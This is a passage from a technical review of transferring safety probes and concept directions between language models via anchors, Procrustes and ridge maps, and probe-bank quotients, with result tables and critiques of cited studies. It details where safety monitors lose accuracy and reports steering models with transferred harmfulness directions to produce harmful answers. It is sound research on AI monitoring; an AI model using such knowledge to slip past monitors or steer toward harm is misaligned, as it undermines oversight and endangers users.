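| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 | 73% |

Each BeaverTails figure is weak evidence on its own. At an unsafe rate of 1.5%, a 200-prompt test set contains three unsafe answers, and one of OLMo's three test sets contained none. Toxic-chat is a better test, where the method worked almost fully on OLMo but not on the other two models. But the standard error for Gemma on Toxic-chat is 0.114, so its true loss could be much smaller or larger.

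The mathematics probe's failure on GPT-OSS-20B is much more certain, because the standard error there is only 0.005, and the model's own probe works well. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's weights. This might explain the failure, but GPT-OSS was also trained differently from the other models. Trivia probes transferred well to GPT-OSS, so the method can work on this model.

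AUROC also understates the loss at the thresholds a monitor would use. At a 10% false-alarm rate, same-model probes on the original six models caught 82.0% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 65.9% on Toxic-chat, while transferred probes caught 63.5% and 53.0%. A 10% rate is lenient, since Anthropic's deployed system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic. The comparison also assumes that the tester knows which threshold gives 10% false alarms on the target model.

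### Weak targets and what the trivia probes detect

Much of the loss on two-option TruthfulQA came from Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models, choosing the correct option 55.8% of the time. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the AUROC of probes carried over to it was 0.976.

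Bakker and Louizos found the same pattern with Llama models of three sizes on a larger set of MMLU questions. Rows show the model they trained the probe on, and columns show the model they applied it to.

| Source | 1B target | 8B target | 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe from the 1-billion-parameter model reached 97% of the 70-billion-parameter model's own performance, and it did far better on the larger model than on the one it came from. Bakker and Louizos suggest that developers could therefore build probes on a small model and use them on a large one.

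A simpler explanation is that these probes partly detect which option the model is about to choose. That signal transfers almost perfectly, but it predicts the correct answer only as well as the target model does. The six models answered 68.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly, so a probe that detected only their choices would have an AUROC of about 0.69, close to the transferred probes' 0.73. On MMLU the same reasoning gives 0.87, but the actual figure is 0.96, so those probes must also use something else, perhaps the model's confidence. If this explanation is right, the 1B-to-70B result is little evidence that safety monitors would transfer, and Bakker and Louizos did not run the test on them.

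### Choosing anchors that cover the data

The anchors determine which differences between inputs the probe can use. If an activation moves at right angles to every anchor, its dot products with the anchors stay the same but its length changes, so all its cosines shrink by the same factor. The probe cannot distinguish this movement from one in any other direction at right angles to the anchors. It can therefore barely detect a concept that hardly varies along the anchors' directions, even if a probe on the raw activations would detect it easily.

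Changing the dataset gives some evidence that coverage matters. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the dataset, safety probes and anchors from BeaverTails reached 0.651 on Toxic-chat, while probes and anchors from Toxic-chat reached 0.796 on BeaverTails. The difference was slightly larger when the model stayed the same (0.702 and 0.855), so changing the model does not explain it. Toxic-chat answers were also farther from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails answers were from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor, but only slightly (69.3° against 67.7° on average).

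Drawing half of the anchors from each dataset did not solve the problem. In a variant that averaged anchor activations over each model's own answers, mixed anchors narrowed the gap between the two directions from 0.096 to 0.019 for the average source, but lowered the overall result for the chosen source from 0.750 to 0.704. Adding more anchors did not reliably help either. On two-option TruthfulQA, the result fell from 0.759 with 100 anchors to 0.727 with 400, and the other trivia results hardly changed.

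### Carrying over a direction as well as a probe

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) also uses anchors to transfer concept directions. Its 300 anchors come from 15 sets of prompts in HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks. Four of the sets concern safety and two concern toxicity, so the anchors cover the relevant subjects well.

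For each model, Kim and Han take the last token's activation at one layer, subtract the anchors' mean μ and scale each anchor to length 1. The results form the rows of a matrix A. An activation h then has the coordinates

A(h − μ) / ||h − μ||

Subtracting μ removes any shift common to all activations, whereas the angles used by Bakker and Louizos do not correct for such a shift. A concept direction v is already a difference between two means, so μ does not need to be subtracted and its coordinates are Av/||v||. Kim and Han average these coordinates over the source models to get a common direction c. They then use the target's own matrix A to compute the target's direction as Aᵀc, a weighted sum of its anchor activations. This does not exactly undo the first step, because AᵀAv gives too much weight to the parts of v along which the anchors vary most and drops any part outside the anchors'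 span.

Kim and Han tested ten behavioral axes: refusal, mathematics, scientific reasoning, factual questions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity, sentiment, emotion, gender bias and racial bias. Each axis had 100 pairs of prompts for finding the direction and 100 for testing. The refusal axis contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so it measures harmfulness rather than refusal. For detection, they trained logistic regressions on the coordinates from four models and applied them to the fifth.

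| Target | Mean AUROC, ten axes | Refusal | Refusal, JailbreakBench | Refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Phi-4 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The last two columns use benchmarks that supplied no labelled training examples, although 20 of the 300 anchors came from XSTest. XSTest is the stricter test of whether a probe relies on wording, because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Four of the five models did very well on it. Some of the other axes were easier than they look. Toxicity reached 1.00 on those four models, but its toxic examples were online comments and its non-toxic ones were news articles. A classifier for telling the ten axes apart was right 83% of the time on the same four models and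 16% of the time on Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

Probes transferred from Gemma much better than they transferred to it. A probe trained only on Gemma's coordinates averaged 0.92 on Mistral, almost as good as one trained only on Llama's (0.94). Kim and Han report no probe trained and tested on Gemma, so the low scores on Gemma could mean either that it encodes these concepts weakly or that it encodes them in a form the other models' probes miss.

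They also chose layers using information that a strict test would withhold. For each model, including the target, they picked the layer whose concept directions best matched those of the other models, and computing those directions takes labelled prompts. This probably made little difference, because using the layer five eighths of the way through every model gave a mean AUROC of 0.907 over all five targets, within 0.003 of the main result.

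The directions themselves can be compared in anchor coordinates. Among the four models other than Gemma, the cosine similarity between two models' directions for the same axis averaged 0.79. It was 0.91 for refusal, 0.94 for mathematics and 0.57 for scientific reasoning, so refusal was among the most consistent axes but no more consistent than mathematics. Similarities with Gemma averaged only 0.19.

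Finally, Kim and Han added the reconstructed refusal direction to Mistral's activations as it generated text. They counted an answer as a refusal whenever Llama Guard judged it safe, so a harmless but irrelevant answer would also count. On JailbreakBench, the refusal rate rose from 33% without steering to 65% at the highest strength, compared with 54% for a direction computed from Mistral's own labelled prompts. A random direction of the same strength raised the rate to 47%, so much of the increase may have been unrelated to refusal. On XSTest, the random direction raised the rate only from 86% to 88%, while the transferred direction raised it to 100%.

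## Carrying a probe across by a linear map fitted without labels

Distances to anchors stay the same only if the angles between activations are the same in both models. A fitted map can also undo stretching, because the tester estimates the change of coordinates from examples. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces the method to research on word vectors, where researchers needed only a small bilingual dictionary to learn a linear map from one language's vectors to another's. With two language models, the tester doesn't need a dictionary because both models can process the same text.

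### Fitting the map

As with CKA, the tester runs n unlabelled texts through both models and centers the activations. The centered activations form the rows of X for the source model and Y for the target model. The map M should turn each target activation into the source activation for the same text, so YMᵀ should be close to X.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections:

minimize ||YMᵀ − X||_F subject to MᵀM = I

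The solution dates from 1966, and *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses it to align one model's activations across languages. The tester computes the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, and sets

M = VUᵀ

Both models' activations must have the same width, so the tester may have to pad the narrower ones with zeros or reduce both sets to the same number of principal components.

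Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalizes large entries, with a strength λ:

minimize ||YMᵀ − X||²_F + λ||M||²_F

M = XᵀY(YᵀY + λI)⁻¹

With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares.

A theoretical result supports using a general linear map rather than only a rotation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models of equal width always give the same output scores, an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation, relates their final-layer activations, plus a shift if the output layer has biases. The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank.

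Rotations can still work well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used Procrustes to fit a rotation between models trained separately on different languages. At the best layer, the rotation retrieved the right English–French match 98.1% of the time, and a more flexible map did no better. However, retrieval uses the whole activation, so a rotation that is good enough for retrieval may still misplace the one direction a probe uses.

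### What the probe becomes

The source probe's score is w · x + b. On the target, the tester replaces x with its estimate from the target activation y. If x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, the score is

w · (M(y − ȳ) + x̄) + b = (Mᵀw) · y + b′

where b′ collects the constants. The transferred probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe with weights Mᵀw, and the monitor doesn't need the map once the tester has computed them. In the example where the second model rotated four requests by 90 degrees, M turns (y₁, y₂) into (y₂, −y₁). The probe (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), as required.

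Concept directions need a map from source to target, the reverse of the map used for probes. The two rules agree for rotations but not for stretches. If the second coordinate is three times as large in the target, a probe (a, b) becomes (a, b/3), while a direction (a, b) becomes (a, 3b).

For ridge regression, substituting the formula for M gives

Mᵀw = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹Yᵀ(Xw)

Xw lists the source probe's scores on the unlabelled texts, apart from a constant. The right-hand side is the ridge regression that predicts those scores from the target's activations. Moving a probe through the map is therefore the same as training a new linear probe on the target to reproduce the source probe's scores. This works whenever the target's activations linearly encode those scores, even if the two models arrange texts differently.

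The method is therefore training-free only in the sense that it changes neither model and uses no labels from the target. The source probe's scores take the place of those labels.

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, built ACT-ViT, a detector of false answers in which a separate linear adapter for each language model feeds a shared network. For a new model, they froze the shared network and trained only the adapter, on labelled answers from that model. The resulting detector beat the best ordinary probe in 13 of 15 tests. The adapter is a linear map like M, but it uses labels to learn where the new model encodes the concept. The result therefore supports reusing the shared network, but it doesn't show that a monitor can be moved without labels.

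### How many texts, and which

If the target model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, least squares can usually reproduce any list of scores for 1,000 texts exactly, even random numbers. With 10,000 texts, activations unrelated to the scores would still explain about 41% of the scores' variance on those texts. The tester should therefore measure the fit on other texts. In experiments by Lee and Kondor, probes transferred better when the fitting used more unlabelled text.

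The texts used to fit the map must also vary in the concept. Suppose the tester fits the map in the rotation example on only the two harmless requests, one a question and the other a command. The source probe gives both the same score, so ridge regression has no variation to fit and returns weights of zero, which give an AUROC of 0.5. Procrustes must return some orthogonal matrix, but these texts don't determine the sign of the harmfulness coordinate, so the transferred probe's AUROC could be 1 or 0.

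The same dependence appears in real data. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested topic and question classifiers on embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The table shows how accurate classifiers built for an OpenAI model were on mapped vectors from a Qwen model.

| Task | OpenAI model's own vectors | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on unrelated texts | Unrelated texts plus 128 from the task |
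|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% | 83.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.2% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% | 95.8% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models largely doesn't depend on the task. Their conclusion fits the news results better than the encyclopedia results, where using unrelated text lowered performance by 32 percentage points. For a harmfulness probe, the safest choice is probably to fit the map on a mixture of general text, harmful requests and harmless requests, all unlabelled.

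### Rank and layers

A map fitted on n centered texts has a rank of at most n − 1, and no more than the width of the narrower model. It loses any part of the probe that depends on directions it doesn't cover. Some testers lower the rank further by keeping only the largest principal components, which can discard a concept that accounts for little variance. In a simulation by Lee and Kondor, transfer through principal components dropped from 99.6% to 57.3% balanced accuracy when they added 56 irrelevant dimensions to each model. A full least-squares map stayed at 99.0%.

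The tester must also pair layers of one model with layers of the other, usually by matching relative depth or choosing the highest similarity score. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a small network learn how much each layer should contribute. Working with seven models, they moved probes that detect false answers to trivia questions from one model to another.

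| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller model | Smaller to larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map at the same relative depth | 0.589 | 0.601 | 0.605 |
| Layers weighted by CKA | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.593 |
| Learned layer weights | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.658 |

The learned version is nonlinear, since its layer weights change with the input and it includes a small nonlinear network. Its advantage therefore doesn't come from layer pairing alone. With the same nonlinear network but layers paired by relative depth, AUROC was 0.646 to 0.664. All the methods used about 1,000 conversations, fewer than the number of coordinates in the models, which may partly explain the low scores.

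Gorbett and Jana argue that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers. They mapped activations between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and decoded them with the receiving model's output layer. Answers to multiple-choice questions were 70% and 58% correct with final-layer activations, but never correct with middle-layer activations. However, the output layer is built for final-layer activations, so this test doesn't show whether a probe for a middle layer would transfer. The cross-lingual study, by contrast, found its best matches in the middle layers.

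### Transfer within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They used 180,000 samples of web text and could include every token's activation because both models split text identically. In each pair, they fixed one layer of the smaller model and matched it with the larger model's layer that had the highest SVCCA score. They trained maps in both directions together, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it.

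A map can be tested by using it to connect the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of the other. A model combining GPT-2 small's first layers with GPT-2 medium's remaining layers predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone (a loss of 3.08 against 3.07, where lower is better). The combined Pythia model did worse than either of the two models it was made from.

Chen and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on Pythia-70M and applied them to activations mapped from Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes restricted to a few features lost more accuracy. The weak results for code and language recurred with GPT-2. None of the eight datasets tested for harmful requests.

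A steering test shows more precisely where a map fails. Chen and colleagues computed a direction for each of 20 European languages in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They moved each direction to the other model and counted how often that model answered English prompts in the corresponding language.

| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
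| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Estonian | 36% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

Dutch and Portuguese also transferred well. Bulgarian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Romanian, Slovak and Slovene stayed below 10% whichever way the transfer went. Both models have a direction that works for Czech, so it was the transfer that failed. The French and Italian results show that a transferred direction can work better than the model's own.

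Languages that were more common in the web text transferred better. This is probably because the map had few examples of the rare ones to learn from, although the models may also represent rare languages less consistently. Unusual kinds of harmful request could transfer poorly for the same reasons. Directions for following formatting instructions also transferred poorly between the chat versions of Gemma. Chen and colleagues suspect the reason is that web text lacks the special tokens that mark a user's turn. Many safety probes read activations at or near those tokens, so they could be affected too.

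### When a map returns the target's own direction

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 concepts on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To carry a concept's direction from one model to another, the researchers fitted a least-squares map on the contrasting texts that defined the concept, such as harmful and harmless prompts. They then steered the second model with the mapped direction. The transferred harmfulness direction raised the share of harmful answers from 0–4% to 88–98%, about as much as each model's own direction did. They concluded that simple linear maps align concept representations across models.

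This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were fewer texts than coordinates. The datasets had 128 to 1,000 examples, and the models' widths are 3,584 and 4,096. Let X and Y now hold the uncentered activations, and let a hold the weights that turn them into a difference of means, positive for texts with the concept and negative for texts without it. The source direction is Xᵀa. If the source activations are linearly independent, a least-squares map N from source to target fits every text exactly, so NXᵀ = Yᵀ and

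N(Xᵀa) = Yᵀa

The right-hand side is the target's own concept direction. The map returns this direction no matter how little the models have in common, and would still return it if the tester shuffled the target's texts within each group. The reported numbers fit this explanation. For the concept of accepting shutdown, Llama-2's own direction raised the probability of the matching answer to 60.00%, and directions from the other two models raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%.

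The harmfulness direction was a principal component of the differences between texts, not a difference of means. A principal component is a weighted sum of those differences, so the map returns a sum of the target model's own differences, using the source model's weights. This may also explain why a direction from Qwen2-0.5B made 88% of answers harmful in Qwen2-7B but at most 54% in Qwen2-0.5B. Qwen2-7B's own direction also produced 88% in that model.

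Fitting the map on a different concept avoids the problem. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 50 requests.

| Steered model | Source of the direction | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen2-7B | Llama-2-7B | 90% | 42% |
| Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 32% |
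| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | 96% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | 98% | 64% |

Transfer became much weaker in five of the six cases but did not disappear. The other concepts supplied at most a few hundred texts, so the maps may have lost parts of the harmfulness direction that more text would have preserved. But Huang and colleagues tested random maps only on seven other concepts, so some of the remaining effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

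### What a map for every concept implies

A map that works for concepts absent from its fitting texts is more useful to a developer, because the tester can fit M once and then carry any probe w across as Mᵀw. But its success is less specific evidence about safety. If probes for sentiment, topic and harmfulness all transfer equally well, the simplest explanation is that the target linearly encodes most of what the source does, including harmfulness. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a general relation of this kind, in which models trained on the same data combine a common set of basic features.

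The harmfulness probe supports a claim about safety in particular only if it retains more of its performance than comparable probes moved through the same map. Limiting the map to directions that a chosen set of probes can detect would also make the test more selective.

### High cosine, failed classifier

*Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, a small exploratory study published as a blog note, looks for a single direction of unsafe content across seven models. The author computed a direction for each model from 300 safe and 300 unsafe prompts, then used ridge maps fitted on 3,000 harmless instructions to bring the directions into the space of a reference model. The three Pythia models shared one reference model, and the four larger models shared another. The leading singular vector of each group served as that group's "universal" direction, whose cosine with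 the models' mapped directions averaged about 0.72.

| Model | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, universal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The cosine is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems, because the universal direction was computed from the same directions it was compared with. Even if the directions in a group were all at right angles to each other, their root-mean-square cosine with the leading vector would be 0.58 for three models and 0.5 for four. The study also used labels from every model, including Llama-2-13B-Chat, so it was an easier test than moving a probe to a model without using labels from that model.

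A cosine measures the angle between two directions, not how widely activations spread along them. A direction with a cosine of 0.72 to the model's own direction also has a component of 0.69 at right angles to the model's own. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts lie two standard deviations apart along the model's own direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If activations spread ten times as widely along the other component, without regard to safety, the AUROC falls to 0.56. The cosine also doesn't depend on length, so it can stay high even if the map shrinks the safety direction until other variation outweighs it. Maps fitted only on harmless instructions seem especially prone to this shrinking.

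Spread alone would bring the AUROC close to 0.5, so it doesn't explain the 0.23. If the same map carries the directions and the activations, a positive cosine guarantees that the unsafe prompts used to compute the direction score higher on average than the safe ones. But most pairs of unsafe and safe prompts can still be ranked the wrong way. If four unsafe prompts score 10, −1, −1 and −1 and four safe ones all score 0, the unsafe average is higher, yet the AUROC is 0.25. The ranking could also reverse on new prompts that differ from the original ones. The note attributes the result to differences in safety training between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which is possible but untested. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.23 into 0.77, but a tester would need labels from Llama-2-13B-Chat to know that the sign should be reversed.

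## Telling a transferred concept from a map that transfers everything

A linear map that carries probes for every concept gives little evidence about safety in particular, so Lee and Kondor propose a more selective one. The tester chooses a set of source probes, called a bank, and the map keeps only the directions that those probes can detect. A concept that no probe in the bank covers should then fail to transfer.

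### From equal outputs to shared directions

The argument starts with Lee and Kondor's result for two models of the same width with the same output scores. The proof is short. A language model's output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation is the token's score. Pick as many tokens as the activation has coordinates, with linearly independent vectors, and stack those vectors as the rows of L for the source model and L′ for the target. If the scores agree on every text, then Lx = L′y, so

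x = L⁻¹L′y

The same matrix converts y into x for every text. Language models turn these scores into probabilities, which don't change if every score rises by the same amount. Subtracting one token's score from all the others removes that unknown amount, and the proof still holds. Output biases add a constant shift, which makes the map affine.

A linear probe remains linear after an affine change of coordinates. A probe restricted to a few coordinates may no longer be restricted to a few afterward, because the map mixes the coordinates. Lee and Kondor proved that the only finite-dimensional families of continuous probes closed under every affine change are the polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree-1 case.

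Some monitors need a quadratic (degree 2) combination of probe scores. A model makes a policy error if it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so a monitor for these errors has to combine a probe for harmful requests with a probe for refusals. A linear combination of the two scores detected policy errors with an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic one reached 0.974.

A bank of probes uses only part of the information in an activation. If we treat two activations as the same whenever every probe gives them equal scores, the resulting space is called the probe-visible quotient. With 11 independent probes it has 11 dimensions, even if each activation has 3,584 numbers. Lee and Kondor proved that if two models have linear probes that give the same scores for the same concepts, an invertible linear map connects their quotients. The models may differ in width, and the probes may read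 any layer. But the theorem assumes that both models encode the concepts linearly, so it can't be used to show that they do.

### Where the proof stops

Equal outputs imply matching activations only at the final layer, and only when the outputs are exactly equal. But the experiments on safety probes mostly used activations from three quarters of the way through models that give different outputs.

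*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains an earlier proof of the exact result. That result does not automatically extend to models whose outputs are only nearly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that two models can have almost the same output probabilities even when no linear map relates their final activations. They also found image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

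Two models can have nearly identical output distributions but score unlikely tokens very differently. Suppose both give the likeliest next token a probability of 99.98%. The first model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.019% and 0.001%, and the second swaps them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is only about 0.0005. But A's score minus B's is 2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second.

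Lee and Kondor's approximate version measures disagreement in the scores. If the two models' scores differ by ε (root mean square), some linear map matches their final activations to within ε/σ. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the target's output matrix, which is how much the scores change per unit of movement in the activation direction that affects them least. This is consistent with the result of Nielsen and colleagues, because in their construction the output vectors grow longer while the activations stay fixed, so ε and σ grow together and ε/σ doesn't shrink.

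A similar bound applies to banks at any layer. The error in the quotient coordinates is at most δ/σ, where δ is the mismatch between the two banks' scores after the best linear remixing and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the source bank. For two probe vectors of length 1, σ is 1 when they are at right angles and 0.12 when they are 10 degrees apart, which makes the bound about eight times as large for the same δ. Only an experiment can show whether δ is small for a particular pair of models.

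### Building the quotient

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a set of linear probes on the source model and stack their weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in activation space, and the singular values show how strongly the bank responds to each. Keep the directions whose singular value exceeds a thousandth of the largest, and make them the rows of Q.
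3. Run unlabelled texts through both models and fit a ridge regression that predicts the source's quotient coordinates, Qx, from the target's activation y.
4. Apply the source probes to the predicted coordinates.

For a concept outside the bank, the in-span fraction (ISF) measures how much of its source probe w the bank covers:

ISF = ||Qw||² / ||w||²

Suppose the bank contains the probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which together cover the first two coordinates. A new probe (0.6, 0, 0.8) has an ISF of 0.36, and the quotient keeps only (0.6, 0, 0). Probes in the bank have an ISF of about 1. The calculation uses only the source model, but it requires a source probe for the new concept.

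The quotient map is closely related to the map for the whole activation. Ridge regression fits each output separately, so if M is the full-space map, the regression in step 3 gives QM. The transferred weights are therefore

Mᵀ(QᵀQw)

instead of Mᵀw. QᵀQw is the part of w that the bank covers, so the quotient method trims the probe and then uses the same map as before. It leaves probes in the bank untouched, and the two methods give them identical results. The methods differ only on concepts outside the bank.

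### A simulation in which the answer is known

Lee and Kondor first tested the method on artificial activations. Eight hidden variables determined all the concepts. Both models shared these variables, mixed into 64 coordinates in the source and 128 in the target. Each model also had up to 56 dimensions of its own irrelevant variation. The bank held five probes, which covered five of the eight shared dimensions. They learned the map from 5,000 unlabelled pairs.

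| Balanced accuracy | Concept inside the bank's span | Concept outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient, no irrelevant dimensions | 0.997 | 0.484 |
| Quotient, 56 irrelevant dimensions | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| Full-space map, no irrelevant dimensions | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Full-space map, 56 irrelevant dimensions | 0.990 | 0.989 |

The quotient rejects the uncovered concept, while the full-space map transfers it. This transfer is correct because the target contains all eight variables. The simulation has no concept that exists in the source but is missing from the target, so it doesn't test whether the quotient would detect one.

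A second simulation gradually rotated a concept out of the bank's span. When variables are spread equally in all directions, two linear rules at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/180° of inputs, so based on geometry alone, a trimmed probe should have an accuracy of 1 − θ/180°.

| Angle to the bank's span | ISF | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy through the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
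| 30° | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.827 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.508 |

The prediction doesn't involve the target model. The trimmed probe would do just as badly on its source model, so the drop in accuracy comes from trimming the probe rather than from any difference between the models. The full-space map stayed above 0.98 at every angle.

### Safety probes on four other models

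The test on real models used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source and a bank of 11 probes. Five covered toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), general harmfulness, sentiment and content that breaks moderation rules. The other six covered narrower kinds of harm. Lee and Kondor fitted the map on about 21,000 different texts and used labels from the targets only for evaluation. As a control, they transferred the probes to a copy of the source architecture with random weights.

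| Concept | Source | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| General harmfulness | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

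Most probes transferred well, even to Mistral, which comes from a different model family. On Mistral, the transferred toxicity probe did about as well as a fresh probe trained on 500 of Mistral's own labelled examples (0.926 against 0.912).

Jailbreak detection on Mistral was much weaker, at 0.669. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Averaged over the five concepts, probes from the source's last layer reached 0.91 to 0.93 on Mistral, those from layer 21 reached 0.84 to 0.87, and those from layer 7 reached only 0.59 to 0.63. However, a tester who picked the last layer because of these scores would be using labels from the target.

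Sentiment transferred best to Mistral, keeping 99% of the source model's above-chance performance. General harmfulness kept 94%, toxicity 89%, moderation 82% and jailbreaking 36%. These results don't suggest that the models share safety concepts more closely than other concepts.

Lee and Kondor also used the transferred bank to choose among eight answers to each prompt. The program picked the answer with the lowest risk score and refused if all eight scored too high. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.5% to 6.0% for Qwen and from 0% to 5.0% for Mistral. The quotient and the full-space map gave the same compliance rates, as expected for probes in the bank. These results show the transferred probes are useful but don't help distinguish the two maps.

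### What the control with random weights rules out

Even a language model with random weights carries patterns in the text into its activations, and a probe can use them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through such a model, and a simple probe on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard analysis found responses to pictures of people.

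A map fitted to an untrained network can use the same patterns, since moving a probe through the map amounts to training a new probe on the source probe's scores. On general harmfulness, the untrained control scored 0.632, which is 0.132 above chance and nearly half of Mistral's margin of 0.273. The control's toxicity score of 0.580 is also above chance, with a margin of error of about 0.03. On jailbreaking, sentiment and moderation, the control was indistinguishable from guessing.

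Of the four targets, only Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has the same architecture as the control. Lee and Kondor used the same texts and fitting procedure for both, so the large gaps between these two must come from training. The other targets also differ from the control in size or design, which could explain part of their gaps. Training teaches a model about topics, tone and grammar as well as harm, and the probe's transfer could depend on any of these. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends further controls for narrower questions, such as partly trained models or models in which only some blocks have random weights. For a safety probe, another useful control would be a model that has learned language but has had no safety training. Even beating all these controls would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

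### Comparison with word counts

A classifier that reads only the words of a prompt works with any model, because it uses no activations. Lee and Kondor trained one on the frequencies of single words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer terms, and compared it with probes transferred to Qwen2.5-3B. They also built test sets in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary.

| Concept | Word counts, standard test | Transferred probe, standard test | Word counts, similar vocabulary | Transferred probe, similar vocabulary |
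|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.725 | 0.767 |

The transferred probes clearly detect more than a word-count classifier does for toxicity and sentiment. When Lee and Kondor removed every test example that contained any of the 50 most predictive words, the word-count classifier's AUROC for toxicity dropped to 0.751, while the transferred probe's was 0.969.

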